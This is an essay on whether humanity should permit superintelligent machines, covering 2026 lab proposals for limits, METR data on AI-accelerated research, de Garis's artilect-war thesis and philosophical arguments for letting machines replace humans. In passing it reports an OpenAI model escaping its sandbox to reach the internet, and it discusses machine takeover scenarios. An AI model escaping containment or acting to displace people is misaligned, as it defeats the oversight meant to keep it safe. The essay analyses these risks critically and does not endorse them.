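# Whether humanity should permit machines to surpass human intelligence

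## What is being asked, and how close machines are

The question of whether humanity should permit machines to surpass human intelligence concerns machines that do not yet exist, which would outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking, including designing more machines. Advocates expect cures for disease and much faster science. Opponents fear that people would lose control of their own future, and some fear human extinction. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, asked for limits on their own work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a ceiling on how far machines may exceed people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

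### Several questions in one

People who give the same yes-or-no answer to "Should we permit machines to surpass human intelligence?" may still disagree about nearly everything, because they interpret the question differently.

One question is whether anyone should ever build a machine that surpasses human intelligence. Few public statements answer it outright. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control in building it, which amounts to a conditional yes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition that stays until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. People can sign it whether they expect scientists to reach that consensus in ten years or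 never, so it leaves open whether superintelligence should ever be built.

Timing is a separate matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still holds that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow down to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he also revises his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85. Slowing down helps only if developers can use the extra time to identify the dangers. Amodei believes that careful developers can do so, while Häggström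 does not think slowing down would make development safe.

The question is also how far machines should be allowed to surpass us. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". Someone could accept a machine slightly better than the best human scientist but refuse one whose reasoning no scientist could follow, and a plain yes or no would not express that view.

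Finally, the word "permit" implies that someone can refuse. Labs now make most of the decisions themselves. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complains that it makes such choices without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. If he is right, a lab that refuses to go ahead takes itself out of the competition but does not stop the others.

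### What would count as superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine, or group of machines, that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis called such machines "artilects". The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence in almost the same words as above, but a statute would need a definition that a court could apply.

The definition requires a machine to outperform people by some margin across a broad range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not meet it because it could only play chess. A machine that merely matched people across that range would not meet it either. Many writers call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though usage varies.

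The gap between matching people and greatly outperforming them may be narrower than it looks, because the definition covers groups of machines, and software is easy to copy. A thousand tireless copies of a program as capable as a competent engineer might outproduce any human team without being geniuses. OpenAI's own staff already work with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" a day, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

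"All humans" is also ambiguous, because outdoing every individual is different from outdoing everyone working together. In mathematics, the average adult cannot state the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, so a program that could pass a university examination on it would be smarter than the average person in that respect. Outdoing the best living number theorist is much harder. Outdoing all number theorists together is harder still, since they read and correct one another's work, and even they had failed to prove the conjecture for more than a century and a half. In late November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported, in *AI #196*, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check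 each step.

If the proof stands, it suggests that a machine has surpassed humanity at number theory, because everyone working together had failed at this problem. But Claude worked with a mathematician and learned its mathematics from what people had published, so one could equally credit the achievement to humanity using a new tool. The choice of standard matters in practice because a limit set at the level of the best expert would take effect much earlier than one set at the level of all people working together, and in some fields it would apply already.

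### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. It is difficult because nobody writes a modern model's aims into its code. Developers instead train the model by letting it produce answers or actions, scoring the results, and adjusting billions of internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Behaviour that scores well may not be what the developers wanted, and they cannot simply tell what the model's aims are by reading those numbers. OpenAI's September pause came after one of its models broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI also reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It doubts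 that alignment would be enough, since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if its reasoning were far beyond their understanding. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to limit machine ability even if alignment research succeeds.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. It worries people because each generation could arrive much sooner than the last. If the first generation of models took 12 months to build, and each generation halved the time its successor needed, the waits would be 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total would never exceed 24 months, however many generations followed. No real process could keep halving forever, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. If each generation saves less time than the one before, the waits may level off, with no explosive growth. The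 dispute is largely over how soon such bottlenecks would slow progress.

The term "recursive self-improvement" also has a loose and a strict sense, and whether the process has begun depends on which is meant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* applies the term to any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and in that sense it is under way. Amodei reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for an AI that builds its successor without human participation. He said on 30 November that models cannot do that yet but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

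### Machine ability in late 2026

The best outside evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

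The figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

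In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do actual work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. These are large gains for seven months, though the agents still failed more often than they succeeded. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI puts the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to iXBT, staff told the company that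 the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra models still came mostly from people and that staff were still better at choosing which lines of research to pursue, though one was not at all sure this would last.

That weakness in judgment is the strongest evidence against an imminent superintelligence. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's tests on publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. In the original data it doubled about every four months. METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. When models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and when models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Newsroom America's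 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, adds that models are improving at test design. The newest, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", against "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The writer Ramez Naam goes further, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in a workplace. He writes that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks by next year that would take a person years, while OpenAI's own agents fail most tasks of four to eight hours. He finds that the gap between the forecasts and workplace performance grew between June and October. This is a serious objection to the forecasts, but the workplace figures are also flawed, because employees choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warns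 that employees may have chosen different tasks as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, a flat success rate could hide real progress.

The measurements are more consistent than the disagreement among people who cite them suggests. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in much of coding and mathematics. Progress has been very fast in those areas and slower where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. A machine that can prove famous theorems but cannot design a useful test is not a superintelligence under the definition above. Whether superintelligence is near depends a good deal on how much of AI research can be checked automatically, since agents that excel at that part could speed up progress on the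 rest.

Forecasts vary accordingly. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Naam rejects the charts behind the shortest forecasts, and the experts in Newsroom America's account agree that definitive answers about automated AI research are still far off.

### The main positions

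People who have thought about the choice mostly defend one of five positions:

- Humanity should let machines succeed it as the beings that shape the future, because the worth of that future does not depend on its belonging to humans.
- Labs should build superintelligence soon, because people now alive stand to gain from it and will die without it.
- Governments should prohibit superintelligence, either for good or until its developers can prove it safe and the public consents.
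- Machines may exceed people, but only up to a ceiling that rises as human ability and confidence in safety grow.
- The question is badly posed, because intelligence is not a single scale on which machines overtake people, or because the real choice concerns who controls the machines.

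## How the choice came to be seen as a contest between species

People wrote about machines as humanity's successors long before electronic computers existed. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter from "Cellarius", a pseudonym of Samuel Butler. Butler, a young sheep farmer, had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, and wondered whether its theory applied to machinery.

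### From Butler to Moravec

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* described the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life". Machines could not mate, but people did the selecting for them by keeping and improving the better designs. Butler thought it only a matter of time before machines held supremacy over the world. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he expected the machines to treat them well because they would need people to build and maintain them. He still ended the letter, which Pessimists Archive reprints in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of "every machine of every sort". He argued that if society could no longer manage without machines, this proved the servitude had already begun.

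In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a whole country has acted on that advice. The machine chapters, reproduced in *The Book of Machines*, tell of a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that halved the population. The anti-machinists won and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they chose after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle, a device for wringing laundry. Another Erewhonian writer objects that machines are extra limbs, so people who use them are improving themselves rather than raising a rival. Butler was writing satire, and it is hard to say how much of it he believed, but readers in 1872 could already find in the novel both a war over machines and the opinion that people and machines are merging.

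Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, gave a reason to think the change might come quickly. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) supposed that machines could learn from experience. They would then soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his audience to *Erewhon*. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and likely within a thousand years if it came at all. He made the point in a few sentences and proposed no response.

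In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, made the argument that most later writers rely on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people could. Good called the recursive self-improvement that would result an "intelligence explosion". Butler's letter had predicted that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to breed them, but Good's machines would no longer need that help. Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control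 it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the succession. In *Mind Children* (1988) he presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and estimated from trends in computing power that human-level machines would arrive within about half a century. He also proposed that people could copy their minds into machines and so take part in what followed. By March 1999 the idea had enough of a following that Indiana University held a symposium on it, subtitled "The End of Humanity?". The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* called the subtitle reasonable, because Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had both written that machines would supersede people as a species.

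### De Garis's first proposals

In 1989 Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, turned this speculation into a question for governments. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), he predicted that the main political question of the 21st century would be who or what is to be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference on it. He explained his reasoning more fully in a paper written the same year and published in a philosophy journal in 1990.

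De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, accepted that people would build intelligent machines that did as they were told, but he did not count these as artilects. An artilect would redesign itself by trying random changes and keeping the ones that worked. It would need a standard for judging which changes worked, but it would have no higher aim by which to judge changes to its highest-level aims. De Garis thought the standard might then default to survival, as it does in biology. The artilect could lose its concern for human beings as it redesigned itself, whatever moral code its first designers had installed.

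This argument depends on the machine being willing to risk changing its own aims. A machine that cared about people would have a reason not to make random changes to the part of itself that cared, since it could foresee that the result might stop caring. De Garis is right that artilects "could choose" such experiments, but the danger he describes arises only if they do. The later discussion of displacement covers whether competition would force them to.

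He then considered a ban, or at least a moratorium, on developing artilects past an agreed point. He thought that enforcing it would need a world state, and that no such state was likely within the 20 to 50 years he allowed for the technology. Until one existed, each military power would argue that it could not stop, in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". So he recommended setting up a skeleton world government within a generation. But he was unsure that a ban should last for ever, because refusing to begin the next phase of evolution might be a crime on a cosmic scale. He also suggested moving the Cosmists, who wanted artilects free to evolve, to a distant planet where they could build artilects and suffer the consequences. The Terrans, whom he then called "Terras", might reject even that, since the artilects could come back.

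De Garis's later accounts leave less room for a settlement. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised de Garis's interview with *Wired*, in which the Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects and the Terrans go after them to destroy them. Finney noted the contrast with Moravec, who expected the machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time. By 2001 de Garis was writing that he could see no way to avoid a war that would kill billions. He made the same forecast in a book, *The Artilect War* (2005), and in a paper with the same title, which he gave at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008.

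### Trillions of trillions

The forecast starts from an estimate of how far machines could exceed people. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, the 2008 paper, first works out how much information a brain processes. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron connects to about 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

He then imagines a computer that stores one bit on every atom. An object that fits in the hand has about 10²⁴ atoms. If each can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, which is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the device performs

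10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ switches a second.

De Garis rounds this up to 10⁴⁰, which makes the machine 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times as fast as a brain. For a machine the size of an asteroid, he gives 10⁵² switches a second, a ratio of 10³⁶. A rock one kilometre across contains between 10³⁷ and 10³⁸ atoms, so the figure is about right for a small asteroid. De Garis (2001) made an arithmetic error in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, where he multiplied 10³⁶ atoms by 10¹⁵ switches and got 10⁵⁵ instead of 10⁵¹.

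Slips of that size hardly affect a claim about such large ratios. Heat is a more serious obstacle. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and at room temperature each erased bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A handheld device erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off at least about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knows that such a device would explode, so he relies on reversible computing, which in principle erases nothing and so avoids that minimum. His figures describe what the laws of physics may allow, but engineers have nothing close to a reversible machine on this scale.

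Even if someone built the device, it would not necessarily be 10²⁴ times as intelligent as a person, because speed is only part of what makes a system good at a task. Suppose a program plays a game by examining every line of play, with 30 legal moves at each turn. Looking one turn further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a machine 10²⁴ times as fast would see about 16 turns further, because 30¹⁶ is roughly 10²⁴. That would be a great advantage in chess, but it would not make the program 10²⁴ times better at the game. A program that ignored hopeless moves could gain as much on the old machine. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, finds it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in intelligence, because recognising a pattern depends on how well a system indexes and retrieves what it has stored, and engineers can always add speed by running more processors in parallel.

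De Garis concedes much of this. In the 2008 paper he writes that supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". In the 2001 essay he says that massive intelligence requires speed and size but that they do not guarantee it. His colleagues had accused him of ignoring the difference. In *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book, de Garis (2001) replies that building an intelligent being is possible because nature assembles one from molecules every time a baby develops. He says that molecular tools will let scientists find out how brains work, and that engineers will copy the principles into faster hardware.

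That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible, but it does not justify the number. Copying the brain's principles would give a machine as intelligent as a person, and then a faster one. How much better the faster machine would think depends on the task, as the game example shows. The number matters because de Garis also uses it to compare lives. In the 2001 essay he values the first true artilect at a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) human beings. This is the same figure as his ratio of processing speeds, and he gives no other basis for it.

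### What each camp wants

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments. The first three are reasons to build artilects. People live about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and artilects could explore and understand far more of it. Building them would satisfy religious feelings in people who cannot accept traditional religion. It would also fulfil humanity's destiny as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. The other three are predictions that human curiosity, the size of the industry and military rivalry will make artilects impossible to stop. Someone could accept all three predictions and still think that building artilects would be a catastrophe.

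The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to regard people as pests and exterminate them. De Garis compares this to the way people swat mosquitoes without thinking about how intricate they are. Terrans would refuse even a small risk of this, and the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build an artilect. They would also be horrified to see their children turn into something alien, and they would resent the Cosmists for imposing the danger on everyone, including those who had refused it. This last complaint has lasted better than the rest. It does not depend on any of the figures above, and it applies to anyone who takes a serious risk with other people's lives without asking them.

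The draft of the book considers two reasons the Terrans' fear might seem excessive. The first is that artilects would treat people well out of gratitude to their makers. De Garis agrees that this is possible but says nobody could be certain of it. The second is that designers could build in rules like the novelist Isaac Asimov's "laws of robotics", which forbid a robot to harm people. In an extract posted online as *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, de Garis calls this idea naive because a complex artificial brain would have too many interacting circuits for anyone to predict how it would behave.

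The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them believe this would prevent the conflict, because if everyone became an artilect, there would be nobody left to displace. De Garis thinks the Terrans would still treat Cyborgs as enemies, because so much computing capacity would fit into a small amount of added matter that the human part of an advanced Cyborg would be negligible.

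De Garis says he belongs to both main camps. In 2001 he wrote that never creating artilects would be a greater tragedy than seeing the human species wiped out, and admitted that this "sounds monstrous". He also wrote that a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, but he was raising the alarm because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop him.

### The first-strike argument

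De Garis does not think that the two camps will fight merely because they disagree. His argument is about timing:

1. Artilects, once they exist, could easily defeat any human opponent.
2. The Terrans therefore have to stop the Cosmists before anyone completes an artilect or an advanced Cyborg.
3. As machines improve each year, the time left for doing so runs out, and the Terrans prepare to strike first.
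4. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning as well as anyone, so they arm themselves.
5. The Terrans seize power and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, the Cosmists strike back, and a war begins with the weapons of the late 21st century.

Step 1 is plausible for the machines de Garis describes, but his definition excludes any machine that people have managed to keep obedient. If alignment works, the machines themselves would not threaten the Terrans in that way, though the Terrans might still fear whoever controlled the machines.

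The second step assumes that stopping the Cosmists means killing them. De Garis expects artificial brains to be the world's largest industry, and an industry that size has factories and suppliers that a government could close instead. De Garis also has the Terrans accept a few million Cosmist deaths to save billions of people, but by step 5 the expected death toll is itself in the billions. A Terran who values human survival and could foresee this would have a strong reason to look for another way.

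The window in step 3 can force the Terrans to act only if they know roughly when it closes and can agree on it. But de Garis describes gradual change, in which household robots get a little smarter with each model and their owners keep replacing them. There may be no year in which striking is both clearly necessary and still possible. Many of the people supposed to strike would also own the robots and depend on them.

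The fourth step weakens the conclusion. If the Terrans know that the Cosmists have armed, they also know that a surprise attack will probably fail, so they have less reason to launch one. De Garis compares the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism. The United States and the Soviet Union also feared and prepared for a first strike, but in four decades neither attacked the other directly, largely because each could have retaliated. Deterrence might still fail between Terrans and Cosmists, because the Terrans believe that waiting means extinction, and people who expect to die anyway are hard to deter. But this holds only if nearly all Terrans are almost certain of extinction, and de Garis reports that most people in his audiences are, like him, highly ambivalent.

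Step 5 is also hard to reconcile with his account of why artilects cannot be stopped. He argues that military rivalry drives their development because no world government exists to restrain the rivals. But the Terrans carry out their purge by taking over a world government, which de Garis in 2008 thought likely to exist by mid-century. A government able to run a global purge could surely enforce a ban, and the rivalry between states would already have ended. He could reply that the industry would by then be too big to suppress, or that the government would be split between the camps. Either is possible, but the outcome would then be uncertain, whereas he presents the war as close to inevitable.

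Together, these steps give reason to worry that a race towards superintelligence could tempt someone to attack first, though they do not show that an attack is likely. States with nuclear weapons might be more tempted than political parties.

### The death toll and the votes

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph of war deaths to the late 21st century. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million.

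On his figures, the toll rose by a factor of 50 to 100 in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. If it rises by the same factor over the next 130 years, it will be between 2.5 billion and 10 billion in 2075, and the upper figure is roughly everyone on Earth. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Historians usually put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. With 4 million instead of 1 million, the same method gives between about 600 million and 2.5 billion.

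Three points are also very few, especially when picked from a longer list. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed 20 million people or more by most estimates, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War half a century later. Including it would make the rise look much less steady. Since 1945 no war has come near the toll of the Second World War, which a graph of the three largest wars cannot show. De Garis also raised his supporting figure, an estimate of deaths for political reasons in the 20th century, from about 200 million in 2001 to about 300 million in 2008.

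None of this rules out a war that kills billions, since existing nuclear arsenals might already be enough for one. But the graph could at most indicate how many people a major war would kill, not whether people will fight one over artilects.

At the end of his talks, he also asks the audience to vote on whether humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. He says the vote usually falls between 40/60 and 60/40, and he concludes that such an even split will make the conflict more bitter.

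The voters had chosen to attend a talk about artilects, had just heard one speaker's account of them, and could answer only yes or no. De Garis does not say how many audiences he asked or how large they were, and both affect how much the variation means. With 100 voters drawn at random from an evenly divided population, chance alone would produce between 40 and 60 yes votes about 95% of the time. The votes do suggest, surprisingly, that a fair number of people will say yes when the question openly mentions extinction. But voting "no" is very different from being willing to kill those who voted "yes", and electorates often split evenly without going to war. Properly sampled polls now exist, and this report covers them in its discussion of who is entitled to decide.

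### Warwick, Malcolm and Geraci

Kevin Warwick, an engineer at the University of Reading, shared de Garis's premise that machines would overtake people. Bishop, a former colleague, recalls that Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) described robots with the brain power of an insect and predicted that robots with the brain power of a cat would soon follow. Warwick differed from de Garis about the remedy, because he came to believe that all human beings would become cyborgs. He had electrodes implanted in his own arm to experiment with the idea. If he is right, there will be no Terrans left to start de Garis's war.

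De Garis answers, as he does to the Cyborgs in general, that their growing presence would alarm the Terrans and bring the first strike closer. For that to happen, a large group must refuse enhancement and remain strong enough to attack those who have accepted it. It seems more likely that people would accept enhancement to different degrees, some taking a memory aid and others much more, with no clear line between two armies. Warwick's picture is more believable on this point, although his forecast that everyone will accept implants is just as speculative.

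In *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000), Chris Malcolm, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, collected arguments against the idea that machines would replace people as the dominant form of life. He called the idea "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. De Garis had already answered this kind of disbelief in 1990. He wrote that few nuclear physicists thought hard about nuclear war when they first learned that the uranium atom could be split. The comparison shows that experts can overlook the consequences of their own work, but not that they have done so in this case.

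Bundy (2017), a later Edinburgh critic, argued more specifically in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that successful AI systems were good only at narrow tasks, and that the real danger came from machines too stupid for the jobs people gave them. His point about narrowness described the systems of 2017 fairly well, but it is a weaker objection now that the models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. His worry about unreliable machines in important jobs still stands.

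Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, asked why the idea appeals to people. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books on robotics: alienation in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings to live in it. The books replace God with evolution and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) takes Moravec and Kurzweil as its main examples and de Garis as one of several writers who support them. It contrasts them with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions allow objects to be sacred and priests sometimes blessed new factory robots.

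De Garis would probably not deny the charge of religiosity, since he describes Cosmism as a scientist's religion, and an idea with religious roots can still be true. Geraci's criticism is more useful against particular steps in the argument. People who believe in an appointed end of history tend to treat it as inevitable, and de Garis does present the war as inevitable, even though his own argument leaves several ways to avoid it. The parallel is imperfect, however, because apocalyptic stories end with the faithful saved, while de Garis does not know whether his artilects will be gods or exterminators.

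In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci raises another objection that does not depend on anyone's religion. Machines that answer emails or steer robots are useful but far from godlike, and people who predict godlike machines seldom explain how they would be developed. This is a fair objection to de Garis, who expects neuroscience to provide the explanation but cannot say what it will discover. Good's argument about machines that design better machines is a more serious attempt at an explanation, and Geraci's objection applies to it only if the process stalls early.

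### How the forecasts have fared

De Garis attached dates to many of his predictions. Those that have come due are mostly wrong.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that forces a decision on artilects | 1989 | 2009–2039 | Still open |
| An artificial brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | About 2005 | In 2008 he was starting a four-year project to build a brain of 15,000 small neural networks |
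| Millions of homes with talking robots that clean, teach and keep people company | 2001 | About 2011 | Millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but little conversation |
| Hundreds of trillions of dollars a year in brain-based computing | 2001 | 2011–2021 | Impossible: the whole world economy produced about $100 trillion in 2021 |
| One bit of memory on one atom | 2001 and 2008 | 2020 | A laboratory demonstration in 2017, but no product |
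| Species dominance as a mainstream issue | 2012 | 2014 | About a decade late |

The last forecast comes from *Hugo de Garis on AI*, a profile by Danaylov (2012). De Garis was then advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance and thought the film would help bring the subject to the public.

He also misjudged how machine intelligence would be developed. He expected progress to come from molecular machines that would reveal how the brain works, from quantum and reversible computers, and from circuits that engineers would evolve by random variation. Today's models run on conventional chips, and developers trained them on huge quantities of human writing without first discovering how the brain produces intelligence. He was right that machine intelligence would be based on large networks of artificial neurons, which was far from obvious in 1989, and that their makers would be unable to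 predict everything they did. He expected random mutation to make the networks unpredictable, but training them on examples has turned out to be enough.

His forecasts of political and commercial pressure have proved much more accurate than his forecasts of technology. In the draft of the book he predicted that the United States and China would become rivals over the following half century, and that neither could risk letting the other have the more intelligent military machines. He expected companies to push just as hard, because customers would always want the smarter model. Both pressures are plain in 2026. Amodei's case against stopping rests partly on what authoritarian states might build first, and OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI did pause, which is hard to reconcile with de Garis's account of unstoppable momentum.

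The draft also lists questions that de Garis imagined robot owners asking as their machines improved. One is whether to limit a robot's intelligence so that it stays useful without becoming threatening. A quarter of a century later, Altman asked nearly the same question about how much smarter than people AI should become. De Garis expected the public to ask it first and the builders to resist any limit, but in November 2026 two of the leading builders were themselves asking for limits. They fit neither camp, although their position may have resembled that of de Garis, who went on building artificial brains while warning people about them.

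## The case for letting machines succeed us

De Garis valued an artilect by its processing speed, which gives nobody much reason to care about it. Other writers have defended succession on better grounds, by arguing that machines could live better lives than people do. The argument has four steps:

1. What matters about a being does not depend on its species or its material.
2. Machines could have more of what matters than people have.
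3. A future that belonged to such machines could therefore be better than a human one.
4. So people may let that future come, and perhaps should.

Someone could accept all four steps and still think machines will never displace people.

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He concludes that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to them. Humans would die out by having fewer children, or artificial ones, without anyone being killed, and the last humans would have artificial company. Shiller leaves open whether this is a duty or only the "good and decent thing" to do. He accepts that readers may find the conclusion so unacceptable that they reject one of the argument's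 assumptions.

### Species and material

The argument starts with a claim few philosophers would deny outright. If a friend of twenty years turned out to have circuits in her head instead of neurons, and her feelings were as real as anyone's, it would still be wrong to hurt her. Matthew Barnett applies the same thought to AI in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future systems are quite likely to be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. He argues that anyone who would treat them differently from a human child must give a reason other than that they aren't human.

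According to Elon Musk, Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist", a word philosophers had used for prejudice against other animals. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. The New York Times report draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two of the party guests. In its account, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page then called him a speciesist. Fortune (2023) reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to a birthday party in 2013.

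Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of the insult, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. That position is much harsher than predicting that humans will merge with machines. Musk was suing a competitor when he testified, and none of these accounts includes Page's own version, so the milder view is safer to attribute to Page.

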